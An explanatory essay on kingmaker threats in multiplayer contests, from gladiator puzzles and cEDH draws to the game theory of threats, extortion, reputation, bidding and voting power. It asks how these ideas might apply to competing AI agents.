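# Kingmaker threats among AI agents and how to prevent them

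## What is a kingmaker, and what does it threaten?

A kingmaker is a participant in a contest who cannot win it but can decide who does. The name recalls Richard Neville, Earl of Warwick, who helped put Edward IV on the English throne in 1461, helped restore Henry VI in 1470, and had no serious claim to the crown himself. Game theorists and board-game designers use the word for a position that turns up near the end of games with three or more players. The kingmaker can bargain with other players because at least two of them need the kingmaker's choice to go their way. AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals on someone's behalf, could end up in the same position when several compete for a contract or a share of a resource.

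### Three gladiators

Three gladiators have strengths 3, 4 and 5. On each turn one of them must pick an opponent and fight. The weaker fighter dies, and the stronger one loses as much strength as the weaker one had. The last gladiator alive wins. Only three first fights are possible:

| First fight | Survivor | Second fight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 4 | 4, reduced to strength 1 | 1 against 5 | 5 |
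| 3 against 5 | 5, reduced to strength 2 | 2 against 4 | 4 |
| 4 against 5 | 5, reduced to strength 1 | 1 against 3 | 3 |

The gladiator who stays out of the first fight always wins, because that fight leaves its survivor with a strength of 2 at most, while the bystander still has at least 3. The rules force whoever moves first to fight, so the first mover always loses. Even 5, the strongest, would kill one opponent and then be killed by the other. But the first mover chooses whom to attack, and so decides which of the other two wins. Gladiator 5 can make 4 win by attacking 3, or make 3, the weakest, win by attacking 4.

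A kingmaker (K) is a participant who cannot win but whose action decides which of the others wins. In the gladiator example, K is the first gladiator to move. The leader (L) is the participant who wins if K does nothing, which makes L the natural target of a threat. The rival (R) wins if K acts against L. K can pass in most other contests, but in the arena K has to attack somebody, so either opponent could be the leader.

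*The Kingmaking Nuance* (Hammond, 2023) describes a real case with all three roles, using invented names for the players. It happened in a 2022 tournament semifinal of cEDH, a four-player form of the card game Magic: The Gathering. Diana was already out. Andrew held a card that would win him the game immediately, and Bridget had enough attackers to kill both remaining opponents. Charlie had only one counterspell, a card that cancels another card. Andrew would win if Charlie let his card through, and Bridget would win if Charlie cancelled it. Charlie was K, Andrew was L and Bridget was R.

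Hammond, a judge and tournament organiser, called this the only true example of kingmaking he had ever seen. Under his strict definition, a kingmaker must be certain to lose, and their choice must decide who wins. This excludes a player who gives someone an advantage by mistake, and a player who stops one opponent while the result among the others is still open.

### The forced-stalemate argument

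The players in that semifinal agreed to a draw. The gladiators can't do this, but many contests allow a draw, and in those K can ask for one. The argument that K can *make* the others accept is called the forced stalemate. It assumes that every player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. Game theorists would express this through utility, a number attached to each possible outcome that is higher for outcomes the player likes better. The definition of game theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* rests on such preferences. The argument runs as follows.

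1. K cannot win, so a draw is the best result still open to K.
2. K proposes that everybody agree to a draw, and adds that if one player refuses, K will let that player's opponent win.
3. R considers the offer. If R refuses, L wins, since L was winning anyway. By accepting, R gets at least a draw. R accepts.
4. L now stands alone. If L refuses, K acts against L and R wins. If L accepts, the game ends in a draw.
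5. L prefers a draw to a loss and accepts too.

Laid out by who accepts and who refuses, and on the supposition that K does what it has announced, the possible results are these:

| | L accepts | L refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **R accepts** | Draw | R wins |
| **R refuses** | L wins | L wins |

R does better in the top row whatever L does. Once R chooses that row, L can no longer win and must choose between a draw and a defeat. The participant in the weakest position has turned a certain loss into a draw and left the strongest worse off.

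In most cEDH tournaments outside Japan, a win earns five points, a draw one and a loss none, according to *cEDH*, McGuinness's 2025 survey of the format. In McGuinness's example, player A starts a combination of cards that will win unless somebody interferes, and player B lets it pass. Player C responds with a card that will probably let C win first. Player D then shows the table a single counterspell and offers a draw. If D cancels C's card, A wins; otherwise, C probably wins. D scores zero either way but would score one from a draw. C is the leader here and A the rival, even though A went for the win first. D is asking C to give up a likely five points for a certain one.

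Such offers seem to have spread quickly once players knew about them. *Forging Ahead in cEDH* (Gilles, 2024) traces their popularity to a tournament game in June 2024. Sam Black, a retired professional player, told the table that he could stop only one of the two players who were about to win. The game ended in a draw, and Black described it on social media. Gilles played seven games at a large tournament that August, and in six of them at least one player suggested a draw or was plainly playing for one. Players disagree about whether this is fair. Hammond thought the draw was an elegant way out for a kingmaker, who would otherwise have to choose a winner on grounds outside the game, such as friendship. He also noted that the kingmaker can compel the others to agree to it. *Rethinking Tournament cEDH* (Baumann, 2024) describes "extortionary behavior" by players who want to secure a draw.

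The general form of the argument, including who accepts first and why, appears in Wikipedia's article on kingmaker scenarios and in copies such as Surf Wiki's *Kingmaker scenario*. Neither cites a source for it. The Wikipedia article also draws a parallel with peace negotiations, in which an outside power can back a treaty by threatening to join the war against whichever side breaks it, but an editor has tagged that passage "citation needed". The argument is therefore folk reasoning that tournament players have found useful, and nobody appears to have stated it as a theorem with explicit assumptions.

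### What mathematicians have studied

The position itself, without the draw, has a proper literature in combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games with no chance and no hidden information. Propp (1998), in *Three-player impartial games*, found the simplest example in Nim. Players take turns removing counters from heaps, as many as they like but from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Let three people play, starting from one heap of one counter and one heap of two. The first player has three moves:

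- Take the single counter. A heap of two remains, and the second player takes it all and wins.
- Take the whole heap of two. One counter remains, and the second player takes it and wins.
- Take one counter from the heap of two. Two heaps of one remain, the second player must take one of them, and the third player takes the last.

The first player has no winning move but decides which of the other two wins. In *Player preferences in N-player games*, Edixhoven and Kosters (2018) use the word "kingmaker" for this situation and credit Propp with the observation.

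The usual way to solve such games is backward induction, which starts at the end of the game, where the winner is known, and works back one move at a time. At each position, it finds the move that the player whose turn it is would prefer, given what will follow. This always yields an answer in a two-player game. Edixhoven and Kosters label positions in the same way for three players, but the label at a kingmaker's turn includes more than one player. If player 1 must choose between a win for player 2 and a win for player 3, the position gets the label [2,3], because the rules of the game don't determine which of them will win. Loeb (1996) argued in *Stable Winning Coalitions* that because the kingmaker loses either way, nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the kingmaker's attitude, even though that choice determines the other two players' results.

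Propp called a three-player position "queer" if no player can force a win alone. In Loeb's model of randomly generated games, nearly all three-player games are of this type. Every such game contains a kingmaker's choice, though actual play may never reach it. To see why the choice exists, take the last queer position on some line of play, one from which every move gives some player a forced win. None of these moves can give the win to the player making it, or the position would not be queer. The moves also cannot all give the win to the same opponent, because that opponent could then already force it. So some moves must give the game to one opponent and some to the other.

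To go beyond the label [2,3], theorists have added assumptions about what a losing player wants. One, decades older than the work on three-player Nim, is that a player who cannot win should hurt the opponent who has hurt him most. Duncan reports in *Mitigating Non-Strategic Coalitions* (2016) that John McCarthy proposed this rule around 1950, while playing games with John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik. Philip Straffin later analysed Nim under this "revenge rule". Robert Li instead assumed that lower places also carry prizes, which gives a losing player something to play for.

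None of this work covers the forced stalemate. Loeb assumed that every game ends with a single winner, and Propp's Nim always has one, so their kingmakers cannot demand a draw. This work is about how the kingmaker will choose, while the forced-stalemate argument is about what the kingmaker can get by *announcing* a choice in advance, which is a problem in the theory of threats.

### Threats, promises and warnings

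In the second step, K threatens to give the win to the opponent of any player who refuses, and promises to let the draw stand if everyone accepts. Both differ from a warning, which only tells the other side what the speaker would do anyway. A chess player who says "leave your rook there and I'll take it" is giving a warning, because taking the rook is already a good move. With a threat, the speaker announces a harmful action so that it will never have to take it, and may not want to take it if the time comes. If the threat succeeds, the speaker doesn't have to carry it out but does have to keep the promise.

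In Hammond's example, Bridget is about to die to an attack from Andrew, and she destroys his most important card even though this won't save her. That looks like spite. But if she had told Andrew at the start of his turn that she would destroy the card if he attacked her, Hammond would regard the same act as sound tactics, because the warning gave Andrew a reason to leave her alone.

A concession is what the target gives up to avert a threat. In the forced stalemate it is a draw, but it could be money, a vote or a share of the work. Follow-through is K carrying out the threat after the target refuses. A threat is credible when the target has reason to believe that K would follow through. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), that some threats are persuasive by themselves, some have to be made persuasive, and some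 are bound to look like bluffs. His test, in words quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes*, is whether the threatener can show that he would "ex post, have an incentive to carry it out", meaning after the target has refused.

Backward induction applies the same test by starting from the moment after the refusal and working out what the threatener would then prefer. A threat can fail this test even if the other side believes it. The lecture notes for Open Yale Courses' *Backward induction* mention a game with a stable outcome, in which no player gains by changing course alone. That outcome depends on a threat that the other side believes but that does not seem credible when one works back from the end of the game.

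A threatener who fails the test can try to change the situation beforehand by making a commitment. A commitment is a step that binds an agent in advance to a later action it might not then prefer, such as signing a contract with a penalty for backing down or handing the decision to a machine that nobody can stop. Reputation can also make threats and promises credible to some extent, but it is easier to build by promising than by threatening. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* explains that each promise someone keeps is evidence that they will keep the next one, whereas a threat that succeeds is never carried out, so the next target has no more evidence than the first did that the threatener would follow through.

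### From players to AI agents

Research on game-playing AI has touched on kingmaking, mostly in passing. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) describes it as a complication of wargames with more than two sides, where a third side can decide who reaches a victory objective and negotiation may become vital to winning. The benchmark games it discusses all had one or two players, so kingmaking could not occur in them.

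Here, an AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act towards a goal, such as by sending messages, placing bids or running other software, without a person approving each step. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose goal it pursues. The operator is whoever sets up and runs the system in which the agents meet. If three small firms each send an agent to bid in an online auction, the firms are the principals and the company that runs the auction is the operator. One company can be both principal and operator, as when it sets several of its own agents to work on a shared project. By contrast, a card player usually plays for himself, under rules and scoring that someone else has set and everyone at the table knows.

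It is then unclear whether the forced-stalemate threat works even among players, giving a leader who understands K's position good reason to give up a win. It is also unclear whether the answer still holds when K, L and R are AI agents, whose goals come from their principals and whose ability to communicate and commit themselves depends on the system's design.

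## Does the forced-stalemate argument work?

The forced-stalemate argument takes K's follow-through for granted. Backward induction can test how much of the argument survives without that assumption.

### The game tree

A win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and a draw scores d, where d is between 0 and 1. R answers K's proposal first, then L does. If either refuses, K either acts against L or passes.

```
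R answers
├─ accepts: L answers
│    ├─ accepts: draw            K d   L d   R d
│    └─ refuses: K moves
│         ├─ acts: R wins        K 0   L 0   R 1
│         └─ passes: L wins      K 0   L 1   R 0
└─ refuses: K moves
     ├─ acts: R wins             K 0   L 0   R 1
     └─ passes: L wins           K 0   L 1   R 0
```

K moves last and gets 0 whether it acts or passes, no matter who refused, so it does equally well by acting, passing or tossing a coin. Let p be the chance that K follows through by acting after R has accepted and L has refused, and let q be the chance that K acts after R has refused. K's announcement amounts to p = 1 and q = 0, but K's payoffs don't favour those values over any others.

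L's turn comes one step earlier. Accepting gives L a draw worth d. Refusing gives L the win unless K acts, which is worth 1 − p. R, one step earlier still, gets q by refusing. By accepting, R gets d if L will accept too, and p if L won't. The result therefore depends on what everyone expects of K:

| What K would do after a refusal | Result |
|---|---|
| p above 1 − d, q below d | Both accept, and the contest is a draw |
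| p above 1 − d, q above d | R refuses and wins with chance q |
| p below 1 − d | No draw; R's chance of winning is the larger of p and q |

Each of these results is an equilibrium, or stable outcome, and survives backward induction. The forced stalemate is in the top row, but L's victory in the bottom row, where p and q are both zero, is just as consistent with rational play by all three. K would much prefer the draw, but that preference can't affect K's last move, because by then L has refused and the draw is no longer available.

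Edixhoven and Kosters found the same gap when they tried to simplify three-player games. They assumed "selfish" players, who take a certain win if they have one and prefer any chance of winning to a certain loss. They then added a "prudent" player, who also avoids options that could turn out worse than the alternatives. With prudent players they could rank almost any two positions, but a player still had no basis for choosing which of two opponents should win.

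### Whether such ties occur

Exact ties also occur in poker, where results come in fractions of a chip and ties should be rarer. This suggests that they are not just an artefact of scoring every loss as 0.

Three-player Kuhn poker uses four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The players may then check (decline to bet) or bet one more chip, after which the others must match the bet or fold. The highest card still in play wins. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a family of equilibria in which the first player always checks and the second player loses 1/48 of a chip per hand on average. The second player can still change how the other two fare without affecting their own result. If the second player never bets on a 1 or a 2, the first player also loses 1/48 and the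 third wins 1/24. If the second player bluffs with each of those cards a quarter of the time, the first player loses 1/96 more and the third wins 1/96 more.

The second player can do this favour without losing chips only if it bluffs in the right way. Bluffing equally often with both cards is safe, but bluffing with just one can be a mistake against the third player's strategy, and the extra 1/96 then comes from the second player's chips instead of the first player's.

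The tie can also depend on the stakes. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2018) studies a smaller game in which only the third player may bet, and varies the size of the pot. When the pot is exactly five times the bet, the third player can move 1/120 of a bet between the other two without losing anything. When the pot is about 6.8 bets or more, the first player can shift profit from the second to the third. But *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2018) describes a version where all three may bet and nobody may bet or call with the lowest card, and there free transfers appear only at pots of exactly 3, 3.5 and 5. Three players make a pot of 3 by putting in one chip each, so the tie does occur in the natural form of the game, though a slightly different pot would remove it.

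Each of these poker players has K's power over the other two, although none can demand a draw or is beaten in the way K is. At equilibrium, they have no reason of their own to use that power one way or the other.

### What breaks the tie

Suppose acting lowers K's payoff by c, perhaps because of a fee or the risk of a penalty. After a refusal, K gets −c from acting and 0 from passing, so K passes. L foresees this, refuses and wins. The threat therefore fails however small c is and however much L stood to lose.

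In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener. He listed four remedies: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational. The schematic diagram in *extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this harm part of the definition of a true threat. A kingmaker that loses nothing by acting has less to overcome than Ellsberg's blackmailer, but it loses that advantage if acting would leave it even slightly worse off.

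If acting instead costs K nothing and K gains a small amount e from seeing L lose, K certainly acts, because passing brings 0. Then p is 1, and L does better to accept the draw than to refuse it. The threat against L holds, and again the size of e makes no difference.

But this preference undermines the other half of the argument. K would also want L to lose after R refuses, so q is also 1, and R can turn down the draw, wait for K to act and win. The stalemate requires K to want to punish *whoever refused*, by acting if L refuses and passing if R does, rather than just to dislike L.

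The revenge rule that McCarthy proposed comes closer. It would make K follow through if K counts the refusal as the worst injury of the game. If R had crippled K's position an hour earlier, the same rule would have K pass and let L win. Duncan notes that blame in a complicated game is often hard to assign, or lies with several opponents or with the player's own mistakes. Propp objected to relying on such rules because they apply only if the opponent can see to the end of the game and recognise that it is lost. The game tree used here does not cover the case where K still hopes to win.

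There is some evidence that people do want to punish those who defy them. In *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), 294 participants played 20 rounds of a bargaining game in pairs. One player could share $20 on terms that favoured the other, or grab $10 more. After a grab, the other player could accept what was left or punish, which wiped out both players' money and cost the punisher between $1 and $5. In half the sessions, the potential punisher could send a message first. In the basic version of the game, players who had sent a threat punished 43% of grabs, compared with 18% for players who had sent some other message. Threats also worked, since 66% of players who received one shared, compared with 46% of those who received another message.

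The explanation Dufwenberg and colleagues offer is anger that depends on expectations. In their model, people become frustrated when the best result still open to them is worse than what they had expected, and frustrated people will pay to hurt the person responsible. Somebody who makes a threat expects it to work, so defiance is a bigger disappointment. The player punishes if

sensitivity to anger > cost of punishing ÷ (disappointment × the other player's loss).

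K loses nothing by punishing, so any sensitivity above zero would be enough. In the experiment's basic games without messages, players punished 65% of grabs when punishing cost them $1 and only 8% when it cost $5.

The difference between 43% and 18% probably overstates how much making a threat raises a player's chance of punishing. Players chose their own messages, and those who already meant to punish may have been more likely to threaten. Across all the games, players punished 30% of grabs whether or not messages were possible. Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute this to selection, since they saw a player's response only in rounds with a grab, and they point to the players' stated plans instead. In the basic game, the average planned chance of punishing was 45% with messages and 38% without. This effect is modest and comes from a game in which punishing hurt someone without giving anyone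 else a victory.

### When L should give in

L has to act on an estimate of p. Accepting the draw is worth d and refusing is worth 1 − p, so L should accept if p is at least 1 − d.

| Value of a draw | L should accept if p is at least |
|---|---|
| 1/2, as in chess scoring | 1/2 |
| 1/3, an equal share for each of three | 2/3 |
| 1/5, one point against five, as in cEDH | 4/5 |

The last row assumes that players value each tournament point equally. In that case, a cEDH player who is about to win should refuse the draw unless K is at least 80% likely to follow through. If L knows nothing about K and puts the chance at one half, L should refuse when a draw is worth less than half a win, and is indifferent when it is worth exactly half.

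K could ask for a payment instead. Suppose winning is worth V to L and K asks for x. If L refuses, it still wins with chance 1 − p. If L pays, K might help R anyway, perhaps because R has made it an offer. Call the chance of that r. Paying is worthwhile only if

(1 − r)V − x ≥ (1 − p)V, which simplifies to x ≤ (p − r)V.

With a prize of 100, p = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the limit is 50. If L pays 50, it has a 90% chance of the prize, worth 90, and is left with 40 on average. If L refuses, it has a 40% chance of the prize, which is also worth 40.

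Paying K helps L only if it lowers the chance that K acts, which is why r is subtracted from p. A K that simply wants L to lose would act whether or not L had paid, so p and r are both 1, and L should pay it nothing. The same K could still get a draw out of L if R had somehow agreed to it, because a draw ends the contest and leaves K no chance to go back on its word.

### What R wants, and whether the deal lasts

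Only L gives anything up in the forced stalemate. R was losing anyway, so R gains from the draw, and K's threat to let L win puts no pressure on R.

R may want more than a draw. If R accepts and L then refuses, R wins with probability p, which is better for R than the draw whenever p is greater than d. L won't accept unless p is at least 1 − d. So if a draw is worth less than half a win, any threat strong enough to make L accept also makes R hope that L will refuse. With d = 1/3 and p = 0.8, L prefers a draw worth 0.33 to a 20% chance of winning, but R would rather have the 80% chance than the draw. Both can want the draw only if d is above 1/2 and p is between 1 − d and d.

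R would be unwise to refuse openly, because K has promised to pass in that case. But R can accept and then tell L that K is bluffing. If L believes R and K was serious, R wins. The table in the first section doesn't show this possibility because it lists accepting as R's last move.

The draw also has to bind everybody. In a card tournament, the game ends when the players agree to a draw, but in other contests L may have to give up its winning move and trust R not to make its own. If the truce holds with probability s, and L loses when it breaks down, L should accept only if s × d is at least 1 − p. With a draw worth 1/2 and a truce that holds four times in five, p has to be at least 0.6, compared with 0.5 if the truce were certain to hold.

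Paying also has the drawback that K can ask again. In the example with a prize of 100, suppose L expects K to return with one final demand for 50. L's position just before that demand is worth 40, the same as refusing now, so L has no reason to pay anything the first time. If L doesn't expect the second demand, it pays 50. When K returns, under the rule L should again pay up to 50, because the first 50 is gone whatever L does. L could end up paying 100 for a prize of 100 that it may still lose. The x in the rule should therefore be everything L expects to pay, not just the current demand.

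In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) analysed a threatener who cannot commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses, or to holding back if the victim pays. The threat can be carried out only once. If carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, the victim pays nothing. If the threatener would gain by it and the number of periods is limited, the victim also pays nothing, and the threatener carries out the threat. With no fixed last period, however, the victim may keep paying, and the threatener holds back so that the payments continue.

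*Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides, works through the reasoning. In each period the victim can pay, and the threatener then decides whether to carry out the threat, which would give it a benefit of b and the victim a loss of v. If b is positive and there is a last period, the threatener will carry out the threat in that period whatever it has been paid, because there are no more payments to wait for. The victim knows this and doesn't pay in the last period. The threatener therefore has nothing to wait for in the period before, either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the victim never pays.

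If the game has no last period, any payment between (1 − δ)b and (1 − δ)v per period can be an equilibrium, where δ is the value of a payment next period relative to the same payment now. With δ = 0.9, b = 20 and v = 100, the victim pays between 2 and 10 per period. At 2, the threatener does equally well by waiting or attacking. Both sides keep to the arrangement because, after one missed payment, they would both expect no further payments and an immediate attack. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the victim pays nothing and the threatener attacks at once.

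K neither gains nor loses by acting, so it falls between Shavell and Spier's two cases. In one, the threatener loses by acting, so it won't act even if the victim refuses to pay. In the other, it gains by acting, so it will act even if the victim pays. Because K is indifferent, it could act if L refuses and hold back if L pays, even in the last period. The forced stalemate depends on K following this plan, but K has no reason to choose it over any other, so L would be paying on a guess that K will follow it.

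### When K will play again

K may have such a reason if it expects to meet other leaders, since later targets might hear how it treated this one. The standard puzzle about such reputations comes from Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974). A chain store has a branch in each of twenty towns, and one local competitor after another decides whether to enter. The chain can either share the market with each newcomer or fight it at a loss. One would expect the chain to fight the early ones to scare off the rest.

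Backward induction gives a different answer, as the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain shares the market. Everybody knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town can't deter the twentieth competitor, and the chain shares there as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights. Selten found it disturbing that this reasoning conflicts with plausible behaviour, and thought that explaining what people do would take a theory of limited rationality.

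If following through on a threat leaves K even slightly worse off, its threats unravel in the same way. If it leaves K no worse off, the unravelling need not begin, because K has no reason to back down even in its last contest. Later targets may then treat a single failure to follow through as proof that K bluffs, in which case K would strictly prefer to follow through in every contest except the last, to preserve its chance of later draws.

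Reputation can also work when carrying out a threat hurts the threatener, provided the targets are slightly unsure what kind of threatener they face. Kreps and Wilson showed this for the chain store in 1982, and *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) extended their model to an extorter who meets one victim after another. Its main example is a corrupt judge who gives harsher sentences to defendants who won't pay, so that later defendants will. The judge is either "tough" and always punishes a refusal, or "weak" and punishes only when doing so is in the judge's interest.

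Suppose an extorter threatens two victims in turn, a punishment costs the victim 5 and the extorter 1, and the victims initially see a 10% chance that the extorter is tough. The second victim has little to fear, because a weak extorter has no later victims to influence. The first victim faces a much greater risk. In the equilibrium that Dal Bó and colleagues construct, a weak extorter punishes the first refusal about 44% of the time, so the total risk of punishment, including the chance that the extorter is tough, is 50%. After seeing a punishment, the second victim puts the chance of toughness at 20% and will pay up to 1 to avoid the risk, which is exactly what the punishment cost the extorter. If the extorter had let the refusal go, the second victim would know it was weak and pay nothing.

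For L, this means that p depends on who comes next. The same K, with the same reputation for toughness, would be a 50% risk to the first target and a 10% risk to the last. A longer line of targets makes the effect much stronger. If the punishment takes 1.3 from the victim and 1 from the extorter, the formula in the paper implies that, with two victims to go, even a weak extorter is sure to punish when the suspicion that it is tough is above 77%. With ten victims to go, a suspicion of one in a thousand is enough.

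All of this requires later targets to see what happened. The victims in the model observe every earlier refusal and punishment. But in Kuhn poker the favour is bluffing a little more often, and Billingham points out that players can only estimate each other's frequencies from the hands they see. A kingmaker gains little reputation from following through if it looks like ordinary play.

L may also have future dealings to consider. *Schelling on bargaining* notes that a repeat negotiator can sensibly refuse a profitable deal if later partners would see compromise as weakness. L may also get its own turn as kingmaker. When the seats rotate in Billingham's smaller game, a player whom the other two have teamed up against sits in the third seat for one deal in three, and can then choose which of them to favour if the pot is five bets.

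## How much can a kingmaker extract?

When K makes a bare threat, L bases any payment on a guess about how K would react to a refusal. If R is willing to pay K for its help, L no longer has to guess, because K then has an ordinary reason to help R.

### When the rivals bid

Suppose winning is worth 100 to L and 80 to R, and helping R costs K 10 in effort, fees or risk. R gets nothing if it loses, so it would pay K up to 80 for a certain win. A payment that R would really make for K's help is called an outside offer. R's best outside offer would leave K with 70 after costs, so L has to pay K about 70 not to help R. That leaves L with about 30.

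Suppose L offers 50 and R answers with 65, which is worth 55 to K. L then raises its offer to 60, and R raises its own to 75. When L offers 70, R would have to pay more than 80 to beat it, so R drops out.

In general, K ends up with

min(V_L, max(0, V_R − c)),

where V_L and V_R are what winning is worth to L and R, and c is what it costs K to help R. The "max" is there because R has nothing useful to offer if its win is worth less than K's costs. The "min" covers the case where R can outbid L. If winning were worth 120 to R, L would drop out at 100, R would pay 110, and K would clear 100.

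When L outbids a serious offer from R, L keeps V_L − V_R + c. K therefore does best when winning is worth the same to both rivals and K's own move costs nothing. L then keeps nothing, and K collects the full value of winning even though it could not win itself.

The outside offer also fixes the main weakness of the bare threat, which fails if acting costs K anything. If R has offered 75, K gains 65 by acting, after costs of 10. L doesn't need to know whether K is vengeful or has a reputation to protect, and the belief thresholds worked out earlier no longer matter. K can tell L about R's offer instead of making a threat. This is only a warning, because K would take the money anyway.

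The figure of 70 assumes that R can answer any offer L makes. If R had to bid first and L bid last, R would expect to be outbid and would have no reason to bid, so K might get nothing. The figure also assumes that payments are due after the contest. If L paid 70 in advance, R could still offer 80, and K would take both.

L may not know how much winning is worth to R, and K has an incentive to exaggerate it. Suppose L can make only one offer, x, and thinks V_R is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. A higher offer is more likely to hold K but leaves L with less. L's average gain is (100 − x)(x + 10)/100, which is largest at x = 45. That offer holds K only if V_R is 55 or less, so L loses 45% of the time, even though winning is never worth more to R than to L.

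### Charging people who buy nothing

The economics paper *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies a seller in K's position, who is selling a single object that harms some of the people who don't get it. Its main example is Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. By one estimate, keeping the arsenal working would have cost Ukraine more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would get them.

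Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up, and both powers paid. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and $350 million for dismantling the weapons, and President Clinton added $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. Jehiel and colleagues also mention that the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China after China agreed not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries.

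K's help fits this model. It is worth 80 to R, and selling it to R would do L 100 worth of harm. L can't avoid the harm by staying out of the sale, since buyers cannot "escape to the moon", as Jehiel and colleagues put it. The seller exploits this with a rule it announces in advance:

- If every buyer takes part and a sale would do more harm than good, the seller keeps the object and each buyer pays an amount equal to its worst fear, meaning the most it could lose from a sale to someone else.
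- If one buyer stays out, the object goes to whichever of the others that buyer fears most.

No threatened agent can leave the paying to others, because K will sell to R if even one refuses. Suppose that if R won, L would lose 60, L's ally would lose 40, and R would gain 70. K could then collect 60 from L and 40 from the ally.

If a buyer values the purchase at more than the harm it would do to the others, the seller makes the sale and collects the difference on top of the sum of all the worst fears. If several buyers meet this condition, the seller chooses the one with the largest difference. If none do, it collects only the sum of the worst fears.

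For the original L and R, the formula gives 100 instead of 70. L stands to lose at most 100, R has nothing to lose because it is losing anyway, and the sale would do more harm than good. The extra 30 comes from assuming that the seller can commit itself. Suppose L refuses to pay 100 and offers 75. K would rather take the 75, since it would clear at most 70 by selling to R. To get 100, K has to convince L that it would turn down 75 and accept less from R, which is a threat of the old kind. R's offer therefore supports a demand for 70, but K needs a commitment to get more. Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that the seller's revenue depends on threats it might not want to carry out when the time came.

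The seller can profit from fear without knowing exactly how much harm a sale would do. In one example, two buyers each value the object at somewhere between 0 and 1, and a sale to either would harm the other by an amount between 0 and 1. All values are equally likely, and each buyer knows only its own valuation and the harm it would cause. The seller does best by selling only to a buyer who values the object at more than 3/4. A buyer who values it less never gets it but still pays 3/8, because if it refused, the seller would be certain to sell to the other buyer. The seller collects about 1.11 on average, which is more than the object could be worth to either buyer.

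Buyers could protect themselves by making a deal with each other. When L outbids R, R ends up with nothing, so R should accept a modest sum to stay out of the bidding. L would much rather pay R 20 than pay K 70. But R could take the 20 and then approach K anyway, so L needs a way to hold R to the deal. Jehiel and colleagues saw the same difficulty in the Ukrainian case. They thought some agreement between the United States and Russia was likely, but found it harder to imagine the United States credibly paying possible buyers in the Middle East not to buy.

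### Two kingmakers

A second kingmaker can make the threat more or less expensive for L, depending on whether R needs help from one kingmaker or both. Suppose L openly makes offers to both kingmakers, R then makes its own offers, and the kingmakers act last. Helping R costs each kingmaker 10.

| | What L must pay in total | With values of 100 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One kingmaker | V_R − c | 70 |
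| Two, and R needs both | V_R − 2c | 60 |
| Two, and R needs only one | 2(V_R − c) | 140 |

If R needs both kingmakers, it has to cover two sets of costs, which leaves it 60 to compete against L. L can give the whole 60 to one kingmaker and ignore the other, because stopping one is enough.

If R needs only one kingmaker, L has to keep both on its side, and R will go to whichever is cheaper. L must therefore pay each of them 70. The total of 140 is more than winning is worth to L, so L offers nothing. R can then make the kingmakers compete and hire one for little more than its costs of 10. Both kingmakers end up with almost nothing, when they could have shared 70 by acting together. L also loses a contest that was worth more to it than to R.

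L can afford to pay two such kingmakers only if V_R − c is at most half of V_L. If winning were worth 50 to R, each kingmaker would get 40 and L would keep 20.

### What two votes out of a hundred are worth

Voting often puts a small group in a strong position. Suppose A has 49 votes, B has 49 and C has 2, and it takes 51 to pass a proposal. The Shapley–Shubik index is a standard measure of how much influence each of them has. Das and Rezek (2018), in *Voting Power*, describe how to calculate it. The voters come forward one by one in favour of a proposal, and the one whose votes complete the majority gets the credit. A voter's score is the share of all possible orders in which it gets that credit. Three voters have six possible orders:

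| Order | Who completes the majority |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

The second voter in any order always completes the majority, because any two of the three have at least 51 votes. Each voter is second in two of the six orders, so C scores one third, the same as the others.

A member's influence can also be out of proportion to its votes in larger bodies. Das and Rezek repeat an example by John Banzhaf in which five representatives have 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes. The representative with 4 votes can form a majority with any one of the others, while the other four can form one without it only if they all agree. By Banzhaf's measure, the representative with 4 votes has seven times the influence of each of the others, and the one with 2 votes has no more influence than those with 1.

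The score of one third assumes that A and B might vote together, which they would not do in a contest that only one of them can win. If a majority of just A and B is ruled out, every proposal needs C's vote. C then completes the majority in four orders out of six and scores two thirds, while A and B score one sixth each. C does even better in the bidding model. If winning is worth the same to A and B, and C doesn't mind which of them it helps, they bid up to the full value of winning and C gets all of it.

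### What small parties and small blocs get

The sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961 that coalition partners divide the rewards in proportion to what each contributes. If C joins A, it supplies 2 of their 51 votes, so by this rule it should get about 4% of the rewards. Political scientists call the rule Gamson's law because it describes real coalition governments well, with each party's share of the ministries usually close to its share of the coalition's seats.

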